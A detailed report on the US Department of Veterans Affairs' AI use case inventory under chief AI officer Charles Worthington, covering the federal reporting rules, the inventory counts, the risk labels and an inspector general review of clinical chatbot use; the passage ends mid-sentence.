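# Charles Worthington and the Department of Veterans Affairs' AI use case inventory

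## Why the VA publishes a list of its AI, and Worthington's part in it

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care, disability payments and other benefits to military veterans. Once a year it publishes an AI use case inventory, a list of the ways it uses, is testing or plans to use artificial intelligence. The 2025 edition has 367 entries, ranging from clinical tools for use during patient care to systems that help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). Charles Worthington, the VA's chief technology officer, was also its chief AI officer from early 2024 until March 2026, a post that made him responsible for the list.

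A 2020 executive order and a 2022 statute require almost every civilian federal agency to keep an inventory of its AI use cases. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules to agencies, supplies the detailed instructions.

### What one entry records

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines an AI use case as a "specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to further an agency's mission and services, to improve its decisions or to give the public some benefit. Agencies had worked from the same definition a year earlier, in the CIO Council's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024). (The council brings together the agencies' chief information officers.)

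An entry therefore describes a situation, and the software is only part of it. If the VA applied one product to two quite different problems, it could list two use cases. A project still in procurement also counts as one. This makes the total a poor measure of how much AI is running at the VA. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that of the 367 entries for 2025, 138 were deployed and 136 were still in development or acquisition. The figure in the headline of Oliverio's article, "367 AI systems operating", is far too high.

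Most entries are single rows in a public spreadsheet. OMB's form for 2025 has 23 general fields, though not every entry needs all of them. The 2024 list, for example, included a generative AI tool (one that produces new text or images) that the VA was developing to automate parts of medical imaging. Harris (2025) described the tool to a House subcommittee in *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*, testimony on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. On the 2025 form, the VA would give such a project a name and an identifying number, state which part of the department owns it and mark its stage as pre-deployment. It would then explain in its own words the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefit (here, better analysis of medical images) and the system's output (here, summary diagnostic reports).

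In other fields of the inventory, the VA has to state whether it bought or built the system, what data was used to train and test the model, and whether the use involves personal information that the agency holds. It also has to name any demographic variables the model uses and say whether the system has an authorization to operate, the formal approval that a federal information system needs.

The inventory labels some AI uses "high-impact", meaning that decisions with significant effects may depend on them. The VA gives this label to the chatbot on its website, VA.gov, Air Force Times reported. Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must answer nine more questions about safeguards, such as whether anyone has reviewed the system independently and whether a person can appeal its result. OMB goes over the submissions with the agencies to check that the required fields are there,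 but the agencies supply the answers themselves.

### The rules, from 2020 to 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020. It required each agency to list its current and planned uses of AI, except classified or sensitive ones, within 180 days of the release of a common format and every year after that (Federal Register, 2020). Agencies also had to share their lists with one another and, within 120 days of finishing them, make them public as far as practicable.

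The list was meant to make agencies review their AI as well as disclose it. While compiling it, each agency had to check the AI it already used against nine principles, including accuracy and regular monitoring, and then either plan to correct any that fell short or retire it.

The order exempted the Department of Defense, the independent regulatory agencies, and any agency wholly within the intelligence community, but not the VA. It also excluded AI in national security systems, AI research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The research exclusion matters more at the VA than at most departments because the VA's health system does a great deal of research. OMB has since narrowed that exclusion. Under the 2025 instructions, an agency must list a research project if the aim is an AI application for the agency's own use, if the AI already significantly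 influences decisions about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move it into operations.

Congress made the inventory a statutory duty with the Advancing American AI Act of December 23, 2022, now a note in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. The Act obliges the director of OMB to require the head of each agency to inventory its current and planned uses of AI, and to have the agencies publish their inventories so far as law and policy allow. Defense and the intelligence community are exempt here too. The Act made the inventory harder to abolish, because a president can revoke an executive order alone but only Congress can repeal an act. Unlike the 2020 order, which has no end date, the Act gave the director 60 days to impose the requirement and five years to maintain it, so it should end in early 2028 unless Congress renews it.

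In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. On March 28, 2024, OMB director Shalanda Young issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). This memorandum, numbered M-24-10, kept the annual list and made it a tool for managing risk. Starting with the 2024 list, agencies had to mark which uses were "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" and report how they were handling the risks.

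Young also made the chief AI officer responsible for keeping track of the agency's AI with other officials, partly through the "creation and maintenance of the annual AI use case inventory". The 2020 order had exempted independent regulators, but they now had to comply. The Defense Department and the intelligence community still did not have to submit an inventory, although Young wanted aggregate figures for uses that agencies did not list individually, such as Defense's.

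Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's order that month. On April 3, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-25-21 to replace Young's. The new document, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to continue their existing reporting, including the annual inventory. Chief AI officers kept their posts, and the copy of the memorandum published by the American Civil Liberties Union (2025) still lists maintaining the inventory among their duties. Vought cited both the 2022 Act and the 2020 order, neither of which the new administration had revoked, as consistent with his requirements. The VA's *VA Guidance Documents* page still describes the inventory as prescribed by Executive Order 13960.

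The labeling and the tone did change. The two risk labels became one, "high-impact", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said chief AI officers were now to be "change agents and AI advocates". Young had already told the same officials to promote AI as well as police it, so the contrast with the earlier policy is smaller than that phrase suggests. Worthington presented the new memorandum to colleagues as clear direction and a streamlining. In an email that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) later released, he wrote that his office would help use case owners meet the new requirements and continue to hold weekly office hours for them.

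OMB's instructions for the 2025 edition required agencies to submit their lists by December 22, 2025 and post a public version by January 28, 2026. Agencies could report 20 everyday uses, such as sorting email, drafting documents and generating code, collectively instead of describing each instance, unless the use was high-impact. OMB said the statute did not allow agencies to omit these uses entirely, a broader requirement than that of the 2020 order, which excluded common commercial products. Agencies were to include a use when in doubt. They could withhold an entry from the public where the law allowed it, for example under Freedom of Information Act exemptions, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

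### Where the list comes from inside the VA

The VA is made up of several large organizations. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs its hospitals and clinics. The Veterans Benefits Administration decides claims and pays benefits such as disability compensation. The Office of Information and Technology supplies both with computer systems. The chief AI officer worked in that office, outside the two administrations whose doctors and claims staff use most of the tools.

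Health and medical uses are the largest category in the 2025 inventory, Air Force Times reported. VHA started early with AI. Under Robert Wilkie, Trump's second VA secretary, the department founded a National Artificial Intelligence Institute to set research and development priorities. In the Nextgov/FCW interview *VA's head of AI sees his role as a 'bridge'*, Worthington said that by October 2024 VHA had moved some of the institute's AI capabilities into a new Digital Health Office. That group helped choose which health care uses to pursue, ran pilots and was about to take on a large part of the risk management.

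Worthington reported to the VA's chief information officer and had only about five full-time employees working on AI. The rest of his influence came from advising the department's leaders and coordinating other branches' AI work through a governance council. To compile an inventory of this size, a staff that small has to rely on what hundreds of project owners elsewhere in the department report about their own work. The inspector general, the VA's internal but independent watchdog, publishes a separate list. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes that list and a statement that the office had no high-impact uses as of November 2025.

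### Worthington's tenure and the editions that are his

Worthington is a software developer who joined the government in 2013 and helped create the U.S. Digital Service, a White House unit that repairs and builds public websites. He joined the VA in May 2017. His official biography, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Charles Worthington*, credits him with guiding the relaunch of the VA.gov homepage in 2018 and the release of the department's main mobile app in 2021. He later took on AI in addition to his work as chief technology officer.

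Gil Alterovitz held the AI title before Worthington. In slides for a federal advisory committee in July 2023, Alterovitz (2023) was listed as "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, VA" and as director of the National Artificial Intelligence Institute. The witness list for a hearing on January 29, 2024, in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), includes both men but gives Worthington's title only as chief technology officer. On February 15, in *Artificial Intelligence at VA*, Worthington (2024) introduced himself to another House panel as both chief technology officer and chief AI officer, and introduced Alterovitz as the chief AI officer of VHA. That was the first public mention of Worthington's new role, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role*. Counting from that day, he had held the post for 19 months when he testified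 again in September 2025, and for just over two years when he left.

One official record does not fit this account. The Department of Veterans Affairs' register of formal appointments, *Active VA Designations of Authority*, lists a "Designation of CIO as VA Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer" dated March 28, 2024. The CIO, or chief information officer, was Worthington's superior. "CIO" may be a slip for "CTO", or the VA may have given the CIO the formal authority and left the work to Worthington. In public, Worthington held the title, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) recorded him under it as a witness on September 15, 2025.

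The lists up to 2023 are therefore not Worthington's. According to Harris's testimony to the subcommittee, GAO reported in December 2023 that the VA had already published an inventory and designated a responsible official, but found gaps and errors in the data. A stored copy of a page from the VA's Office of Research and Development shows an earlier version of the list. That page and Alterovitz's title in 2023 suggest that the early inventories came from the research side of the department, but they do not establish who compiled them.

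The 2024 and 2025 editions can be attributed to Worthington more confidently. He was chief AI officer when Young's memorandum made the holder of that post responsible for the inventory. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure* dates the release of the 2025 list to January 2026, when he still held the post. He was responsible for both editions, but the descriptions of individual projects were largely the work of the offices that ran them.

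Worthington announced his departure on March 12, 2026. Four days later, the VA split his two jobs, making George Waddington acting chief technology officer and Kimberly McManus, Worthington's deputy for AI, acting chief AI officer (MeriTalk, 2026). McManus was still acting chief AI officer on September 2, when MeriTalk covered her talk on the VA's next AI tools. OMB had told agencies to update their 2025 inventories to reflect the April 3, 2026 deadline for putting safeguards on high-impact AI in place. That deadline fell 18 days after McManus took over, so any later revisions to the VA's 2025 inventory came under her authority, not Worthington's.

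## How the VA gathered and counted its uses of AI

Worthington's small team needed project owners across a department of more than 400,000 employees to report their uses of AI. Worthington (2024) set out the procedure that September, three months before the inventory was due, in *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*.

### Collecting the entries

The VA sent a department-wide memorandum that explained the new requirements and asked the owner of every AI use case within scope to submit details through a linked form. Senior members of its AI Governance Council, which the deputy secretary chaired, then repeated the request to their offices. The VA also contacted everyone who had owned an entry in the 2022 or 2023 inventory, because those entries needed updating and M-24-10 had added questions.

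A submission to the inventory went through up to three steps. The project's owner first filled in a short intake form, and reviewers could reject the project if it did not meet the definition of AI or was research with no operational use. The owner of an accepted project then filled in a longer questionnaire required by OMB. The answers also helped reviewers judge whether the AI could affect people's rights or safety. If it could not, the process ended. Otherwise, the owner received another questionnaire, and reviewers checked the project against OMB's requirements.

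The reviewers came from Worthington's team and from the VA's administrations and offices. VHA, which expected to have most of the entries, was working out how its regional hospital networks could review their own entries. Worthington expected the first year's reviews to be mostly manual, and in September his team was still writing the rubric for them. The administrations and offices supplied the information for the inventory, and at the end each had to certify to the council that its part was complete and correct. The council then gave final approval.

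This procedure was still stricter than the one behind the VA's earlier public list. A copy of that list stored in July 2024 includes an entry for a drug company's depression trial. The VA employee who submitted it wrote that the chief of staff of the National Artificial Intelligence Institute had advised filling in the survey as well as possible. The employee added that the software belonged to the company and that the dates on the form were "100% incorrect". The VA published these remarks as the project's summary. Another entry covers three radiology devices. The depression trial entry is also the best evidence that the institute helped collect the early lists.

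Two staff members, Colón Vargas and Mathur (2024), wrote in *Pioneering the Future* on December 30 that the team had started the 2024 work before OMB's guidance was official. The team defined roles within the chief AI officer's office, built early intake tools to gather basic data and gave project teams reporting guidelines. Digital forms improved the quality of the answers, and automated data pipelines handled them as they arrived. Owners who needed help could write to a support address, consult a website or attend regular office hours.

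The post is promotional and gives no figures for how many forms came in or how many projects the reviewers rejected. Its "automated systems" seem to have handled mainly the paperwork. In Worthington's plan, people decided what counted as AI and which uses needed closer review.

Colón Vargas and Mathur acknowledged "significant challenges with timelines and guidance interpretation". The CIO Council did not publish its detailed instructions until August 2024, more than four months after Young's memorandum. Every entry had to state a stage of development, but the council defined those stages only in later supplementary information, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of generative AI at federal agencies. Submissions were due on December 16. The VA had sent out its request by September, so it was collecting answers while the instructions were still changing.

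To cope, the team concentrated on high-impact uses, worked with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drew on existing evaluations. Colón Vargas and Mathur asked policymakers for earlier guidance, more predictable deadlines and open-source tools for agencies with fewer technical resources. By January 2025, Mathur was one of two people maintaining the combined federal list, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

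### Finding what owners did not report

The memorandum asking for submissions could identify uses of AI only if their owners read it, recognized their tools as AI and replied. To help find the others, Worthington's office had begun adding AI checks to approvals that projects already needed, including the authorization to operate, requests for new software and the review of technology purchases under the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act.

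These checks were further along by October 2025, when the VA published its AI strategy, *Building the Future*. The VA wrote that it directed users to the inventory at several points in buying and developing technology. Local sites could use approved AI tools if headquarters could not yet offer something similar, but they were to register their pilots centrally and report the results. The department still called its AI governance "nascent but growing" and said that compliance with federal AI policy ran in parallel with other technology processes.

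### When the lists came out

The 2024 list was public by December 30, two weeks after the deadline, when the post by Colón Vargas and Mathur directed readers to it. OMB had included it in the combined federal list by January 23, 2025.

When Worthington testified in September 2025, he was preparing a December update to the inventory, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Veterans’ Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The VA published it at the end of January 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* attributes the timing, which was similar at most agencies, to the government shutdown and a federal holiday. If OMB keeps to the same calendar, agencies will submit their 2026 lists in December 2026 and publish them early in 2027.

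### Why the totals disagree

Published counts of the VA's AI use cases differ for both 2023 and 2024. The 2023 counts differ enough to change how fast the VA's use of AI appears to have grown.

| Edition | Total | In operation | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | more than 100 | 40 | Worthington, February 2024 |
| 2023 | about 130 (implied) | not given | Worthington to the House Committee on Veterans’ Affairs, September 2025 |
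| 2023 | 40 | not given | GAO |
| 2024 | 227 | 130 | Nextgov/FCW |
| 2024 | 229 | not given | OMB and GAO |
| 2025 | 367 | 138 | MeriTalk |

In his statement to the House veterans' health subcommittee on February 15, 2024, Worthington cited the 2023 inventory and wrote that the VA had tracked more than 100 AI use cases, 40 of them in an operational phase. Government Executive's *Lawmakers urge VA to tread carefully with AI* (2024) reported 100 listed uses, at least 40 of them operational. Testifying again in September 2025, Worthington said that the 2024 total of 227 was "nearly 100 more than the previous year", which implies about 130 for 2023. At the same hearing, Harris put the 2023 total at 40.

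Harris took her figure from GAO's July 2025 review. GAO had counted the inventories as agencies submitted them to OMB, using OMB's combined file for 2023. The review doesn't explain why the VA's total is so low, though it does explain why totals at the Department of Energy and NASA fell in 2024, after the CIO Council clarified what counted as research.

Research, which the 2020 order exempted, may also explain the VA's discrepancy. GAO's total matches Worthington's number of operational uses, which suggests that the file at OMB held only those 40, while the VA's public list also covered projects at earlier stages. The archived copy of the VA's earlier list fits this explanation. It includes working tools such as ClearRead CT, which screens chest scans for possible lung nodules, alongside a nerve stimulation project that had not begun and a study of diagnostic errors whose only users were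 researchers. This is still an inference, but a row-by-row comparison of OMB's published 2023 file with the VA's list could settle the question.

According to GAO's figures, the VA's list grew almost sixfold between 2023 and 2024, while Worthington's later statement implies growth of about three-quarters. The VA's own lists show that the number of uses in operation rose from 40 to 130. Part of that rise is probably due to the wider search in 2024 rather than to new tools.

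For 2024, Worthington and Nextgov/FCW gave the total as 227 entries, while OMB and GAO gave 229. The extra two may have come from the inspector general's separate list, or they may have been added late, since OMB was updating its combined list on a rolling basis. Neither OMB nor GAO says which explanation is right, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion about the VA.

### What Worthington told Congress in 2024

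In his February 2024 testimony, Worthington also listed examples of AI in the inventory, which give some idea of what the 40 operational uses were. They ranged from speech recognition for doctors' dictation to software that analyzes the tone of customer feedback. REACH VET, a model that since 2017 has identified veterans at the highest risk of suicide, had flagged more than 117,000 people. GI Genius, a device that helps doctors spot precancerous polyps during a colonoscopy, was in use at 106 facilities, and the VA had spent about $19 million on it.

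Matt Rosendale, a Montana Republican who chaired the subcommittee on VA technology, told the witnesses that the department was using AI without informing veterans or giving them a choice, Federal News Network reported. Worthington replied that existing policies governed how the VA could use veterans' data.

He gave a fuller answer to a similar question in September 2025. He said that in many health care settings, staff can explain the AI to the patient directly. For uses without that contact, such as AI in benefits decisions, the VA relies on its published inventory and strategy to inform veterans, according to the House Committee on Veterans’ Affairs transcript. A veteran would have to know that the inventory exists and look for the relevant entry.

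### Inside the 2025 total

The VA's 2025 inventory has 367 entries, 62 percent more than the 227 in 2024. According to MeriTalk, 138 of the uses are deployed, 21 are pilots, 136 are in development or acquisition and 72 are retired. The 295 uses that have not been retired exceed the whole 2024 list by only 30 percent.

The total includes retired entries because OMB requires an agency that stops developing or using something on its list to report it as retired in the next edition. The agency may drop the entry after that. A retired tool may never have been used. In 2024 the office installing the VA's new electronic health record listed one AI project, a tool to sort technical support tickets by whether they might affect patient safety. The project was at the "initiated" stage, which means the agency has documented a need and a purpose. Nextgov/FCW reported that the VA listed it as retired a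 year later.

The 2025 edition also contains roughly 140 new entries. Of the 227 uses listed in 2024, 72 were retired, which leaves 155 to carry over. Subtracting those from the 295 live entries gives 140. This assumes that the VA marked everything it dropped as retired, but OMB let agencies remove entries that no longer met its criteria, and entries already marked as retired in 2024 could also be left out. Each such removal would mean one more new entry, so 140 is best read as a minimum.

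Very little of this growth was in deployed uses, which rose 6 percent, from 130 to 138. Another 136 projects had not started. The comparison is imperfect because the categories changed. The 2024 list had five stages, from "initiated" to "retired", and none was specifically for pilots. If the VA counted its pilots as operational in 2024, the comparable figure for 2025 would be 159, an increase of 29, and most of the new entries would still be plans.

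Like Oliverio's headline, other coverage missed this distinction. In June 2026 GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* described all 367 as "active", and Air Force Times described them as "operating across the agency". Nextgov/FCW's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* (2025) had earlier made the same mistake, describing all 229 entries for 2024 as "in operation".

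### What the entries are for

Worthington said in September 2025 that 82 percent of the VA's use cases came from VHA. MeriTalk reported that 107 of the 159 deployed or piloted uses in the 2025 edition, about two-thirds, had a health or medical purpose. The two shares are not directly comparable because VHA also does administrative work and the second figure excludes projects that had not yet started.

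Many of the health care entries are medical equipment. A VA spokesperson said that "a large proportion" of the department's use cases were AI-enabled devices cleared for sale by the FDA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). This helps explain why the VA's list is so long, since a hospital system that buys scanners and endoscopes with built-in AI adds entries without starting any AI projects of its own.

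Outside medicine, the 2024 list included projects to speed up benefits claims with generative AI and to protect benefit payments from fraud. The VA estimates that one or two in every 1,000 changes to veterans' direct deposit details are attempts to steal their payments. One of its models flags suspicious changes for investigators to check. The health record office had one entry in 2024 and five in 2025, including a planned AI agent to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation.

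Generative AI made up 12 percent of the VA's list in 2024, compared with 29 percent across the other ten agencies in GAO's review. Harris told Congress that the VA had reported one generative AI entry for 2023 and 27 for 2024, but GAO had made the counts itself. It had searched the inventories for likely generative AI and asked each agency to check the results, and the VA did not respond in time.

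The number of entries is also a poor guide to how many people use a tool. In September 2024 the VA was blocking most commercial chatbot websites and piloting a chatbot on its own network. By the 2025 inventory, that chatbot, VA GPT, had more than 95,000 users.

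## How the VA decided which uses could affect rights or safety

If reviewers judged that a project could affect people's rights or safety, the VA had to test and monitor the tool and train its users, or stop using it.

### The tests in 2024

Young's memorandum contained two tests, and a tool could meet both. In Nextgov/FCW's summary, AI was "rights-impacting" if its output shaped a decision about a particular person or organization, and that decision had a "legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect" on civil rights, civil liberties, privacy or fair access to government services. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that affected human life or wellbeing, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, according to Mondaq's *OMB Issues Memo to Guide Agency Use of AI* (2024).

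For either label, Young told agencies to ask whether the output was "a principal basis for a decision or action". That leaves a good deal to judgment, because a program that marks possible nodules on a chest scan might determine which patients get a follow-up, or it might only mark nodules the radiologist has already seen.

OMB listed purposes that it presumed would affect rights or safety, with 14 categories on the safety list. The purposes included election infrastructure, self-moving vehicles, medical uses and biometric identification, according to IAPP's *US OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*. Because medical uses were listed, the VA needed a reason to leave that label off a medical tool.

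Only Worthington, as chief AI officer, could decide that a use presumed to affect rights or safety did not, and he could not delegate the decision. He had to base it on a written risk assessment of the specific system and its setting, and report it to OMB within 30 days with supporting evidence. He could also leave a use in that category but waive one or more safeguards if he found, in writing, that a safeguard would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The VA had to publish a summary of each such decision, as far as the law allowed.

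Worthington's September 2024 compliance plan, as quoted by Nextgov/FCW, said the VA had "elaborated upon these definitions" in an internal document. Staff picked a representative set of potential uses from across the VA, decided together which ones affected rights or safety, and wrote down a reason for each. They planned to revise the document as new uses appeared. It gave reviewers in different offices something like a set of precedents, which they needed because much of the reviewing happened outside Worthington's team. Because the document is internal, the public can't see the reasoning behind the published labels.

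Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to put Young's safeguards in place. These included an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, an evaluation by someone who had not helped develop the system, and a human review at least once a year. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups and consult the communities it affected. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year.

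### What changed in 2025

In early February 2025, about two months after that deadline, a VA governance manager wrote to Worthington that OMB had "paused implementation" of Young's memorandum. On February 26, Worthington attended a small meeting at OMB where selected chief AI officers gave feedback on the planned changes.

On March 2, McManus told Worthington that Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee for White House science adviser, had favored listing only high-risk uses, and that Kratsios's remarks "sounded reasonable". The inventory would have been much shorter, and the public would have learned only about uses labeled high-risk, but OMB kept the full list.

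Vought merged the two labels in April. AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
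- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. OMB still presumes that uses for certain purposes are high-impact, including "patient diagnosis, risk assessment, or treatment" in health care.

The scope of the test changed less than the procedure for applying it. Any "appropriate agency official" can now decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. OMB sees the decision only if it asks. The chief AI officer can overrule the official and apply the high-impact label, and is still the only person who can waive a safeguard. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasized what carried over, while FAS, a science policy organization, described the new approach as a "more flexible, agency-driven model".

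Vought required seven safeguards for high-impact AI:

1. testing before deployment
2. an impact assessment, including an independent review within the agency
3. continued monitoring
4. training for the people who operate the system
5. human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. a way for users and the public to give feedback

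Agencies had to document these safeguards by April 3, 2026, and safely stop any high-impact use that did not comply. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt in or out where possible, but agencies must still apply the safeguards to them where practicable. Young's separate requirement to compare performance across demographic groups no longer applies, although the impact assessment must still cover civil rights and any plans to reduce unlawful discrimination.

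Worthington welcomed the change. On April 4 he told colleagues that the memorandum kept many of the old requirements "but slimmed down", and that the VA should "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". On April 10 he drafted a message to the AI Governance Council and sent it to a senior official for approval, which he was still requesting on April 22. In *Seeking your concurrence on AI message to agency AI leaders*, Worthington (2025) wrote that the new policy meant being "aggressive in seizing AI opportunity" while applying "common sense safeguards" in sensitive areas such as benefit decisions and health care. The VA blacked out most of the draft's list of priorities before releasing it, but one visible item is continuous monitoring and human review.

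### How many uses carried a label

The VA labeled far more of its 2024 list than other large departments did.

| 2024 inventories | Entries | Labeled rights- or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 227 | 145 | 64% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
| All agencies | 1,757 | 227 | 13% |

The VA listed 227 AI uses, which happens to equal the number of uses across the government labeled as ones that could affect rights or safety. The VA's labeled uses therefore made up 64 percent of its own list and 64 percent of all labeled uses in the government. The other agencies together labeled only about 5 percent of their entries.

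The two extra VA entries in OMB's total did come from the inspector general's office, Nextgov/FCW reported, and neither had a label.

According to Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services*, the VA classified 215 of its 367 entries for 2025, or 59 percent, as high-impact. The 367 include 72 retired entries, some of which may be among the 215. The high-impact share of the 295 remaining uses is therefore between 48 percent, if all 72 retired entries had the label, and 73 percent, if none did.

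### Why the VA's share is so high

Nextgov/FCW found that the vast majority of the labeled uses in 2024 belonged to VHA and had a health or medical purpose. Harris told Congress that 72 percent of VHA's uses affected rights or safety. The VA spokesperson who attributed much of the list to FDA-cleared devices added that these had passed the same testing as devices in other hospitals. A label means that an error could have serious consequences, but it is not evidence that the tool works badly.

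Much of the Department of Health and Human Services' work isn't patient care, which may explain why it listed more uses than the VA but labeled only four as potentially affecting rights or safety. In *AI in Action*, the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), wrote that one of the department's agencies uses AI to speed up investigations of foodborne disease outbreaks. She put about 13 percent of all federal uses, or roughly 230, in the health and medical category. The VA's labeled uses probably account for more than 100 of those, which would leave Health and Human Services with at most about 130, fewer than half of its entries.

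Even so, four is very low, and the department may have read the tests more narrowly than the VA did. The VA seems to read them broadly. Worthington's figure for VHA's share of the list, combined with Harris's 72 percent, implies that the rest of the VA labeled about a quarter of its roughly 40 uses, well above the 5 percent at other agencies. Some of that gap reflects the VA's role in deciding benefits, which can affect a person's rights even when no medical care is involved.

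The 2025 high-impact label on the VA.gov chatbot, which helps veterans find information and complete tasks, also suggests that the VA interpreted the category broadly. Another system labeled high-impact fills in parts of the memoranda that claims processors complete about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. Oliverio wrote that the VA reports 98.12 percent accuracy over more than 181,000 forms. If that rate is per form, about 3,400 forms contained an error, so the label seems reasonable even though a claims processor completes the memorandum.

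Medical work is the better-supported explanation, and broad labeling probably contributes too. The best test would be to find a medical device that appears on both departments' lists and compare its labels.

### Whether the safeguards followed

OMB asks about safeguards only for fully deployed uses. The VA had 138 of those in 2025, so it did not have to answer these questions for at least 77 of its 215 high-impact entries. For the rest, the inventory records whether the main safeguards are in place. The VA published the inventory about nine weeks before the April 2026 deadline for safeguards, so a safeguard still missing then was not yet a violation.

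Martorana reported that by December 16, 2024, agencies across the government had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of their labeled uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Even if all the missing reviews were the VA's, the department had completed impact assessments for at least 100 of its 145 labeled uses and independent evaluations for at least 77. Some of the missing reviews may have been for planned tools or for uses that had an extension from OMB.

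At the September 2025 hearing, Representative Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick asked Worthington how the VA kept bias out of its AI. He said OMB required testing "to make sure the model performs well across different demographic groups" and continued monitoring, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs transcript. The explicit requirement to compare groups came from Young's memorandum, which Vought had replaced five months earlier. The VA may still do this testing by choice. When she asked how the VA was carrying out the testing, Worthington said the department had "a commitment from all the use case owners" to meet OMB's standards, but he gave no test results. Harris added that the VA had told GAO it needed more privacy officers.

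Under Vought's rules, the VA must stop a high-impact use that lacks a required safeguard unless the chief AI officer waives that requirement. OMB told agencies to report each waiver within 30 days and to publish summaries of their waivers, with the reasons, by April 3, 2026. OMB's form, however, has no field for why an agency retired a use, so readers cannot tell from the inventory whether any of the 72 retired entries had failed to meet the requirements.

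### One tool with the label, two without

The VA's inspector general found the clearest inconsistency in the labeling, which involved tools that can all draft clinical notes. Ambient AI Scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record. The VA labeled it rights- and safety-impacting in 2024 and high-impact in 2025, and applied the required safeguards. VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat are general-purpose chatbots that staff may use with patient information. Clinicians can give them details of a visit and ask for a draft note. The VA did not label either chatbot, so it did not have to apply those safeguards to them.

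The inspector general first raised the matter in January 2026, in a memorandum that called generative AI in clinical settings "a potential patient safety risk" and found that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve such risks. VA Press Secretary Pete Kasperowicz replied that clinicians "only use AI as a support tool" and that VA staff always make the decisions about care, Nextgov/FCW reported. The VA's clinicians also review what the scribe writes, but human oversight does not exempt a use from the label under Vought's definition.

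VA OIG published its full findings on June 11 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Two VHA employees had built an application where colleagues could share prompts, the instructions that users give a chatbot. Inspectors classified 79 of the 135 prompts there as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing and 6 for other purposes. Staff were therefore using the chatbots for much the same work as the scribe. The VA had no means of measuring what proportion of all chatbot use was clinical, and it can't be estimated from these prompts because staff chose which ones to share.

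VA leaders told the inspectors that using the chatbots was like using a search engine, and that users were responsible for the results. VA OIG called the comparison flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, while these tools combine and transform material into new text, such as a medical record entry drafted from the transcript of a visit. One leader also said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors agreed that this fit Vought's instruction to remove bureaucratic obstacles, but added that the same memorandum requires safeguards proportionate to the risk. Worthington was chief AI officer at the time of the interviews, but the inspectors do not name the leaders they quote.

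The inspectors' best evidence is the VA's own decision that the scribe, which drafts clinical notes, is high-impact. The VA needs a reason to treat the same task differently when another tool does it. The label applies to individual uses, so the VA still needs that reason even though VA GPT is not a clinical product and much of its use is harmless. The inspectors assessed their own use of Copilot Chat this way. They used it to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, checked its output against the originals, and concluded that this was not high-impact because they did not base decisions mainly on it. The VA could likewise have listed clinical note-writing as a separate, high-impact use of each chatbot. Instead, its disclosure for 2025 includes Copilot Chat among commercial products that more than 50,000 staff use for support tasks such as drafting documents, according to Oliverio.

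It is less clear how much harm the missing safeguards might cause. The inspectors cited research by Elham Asgari and colleagues on AI-written clinical documentation, which found a 1.5 percent rate of invented content and a 3.5 percent rate of omissions. The researchers considered 44 percent of the inventions and 17 percent of the omissions serious enough that they might affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Those rates were not measured on the VA's tools. The inspectors also searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That result is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not identify which records a chatbot had helped write.

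VA OIG made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, John Bartrum:

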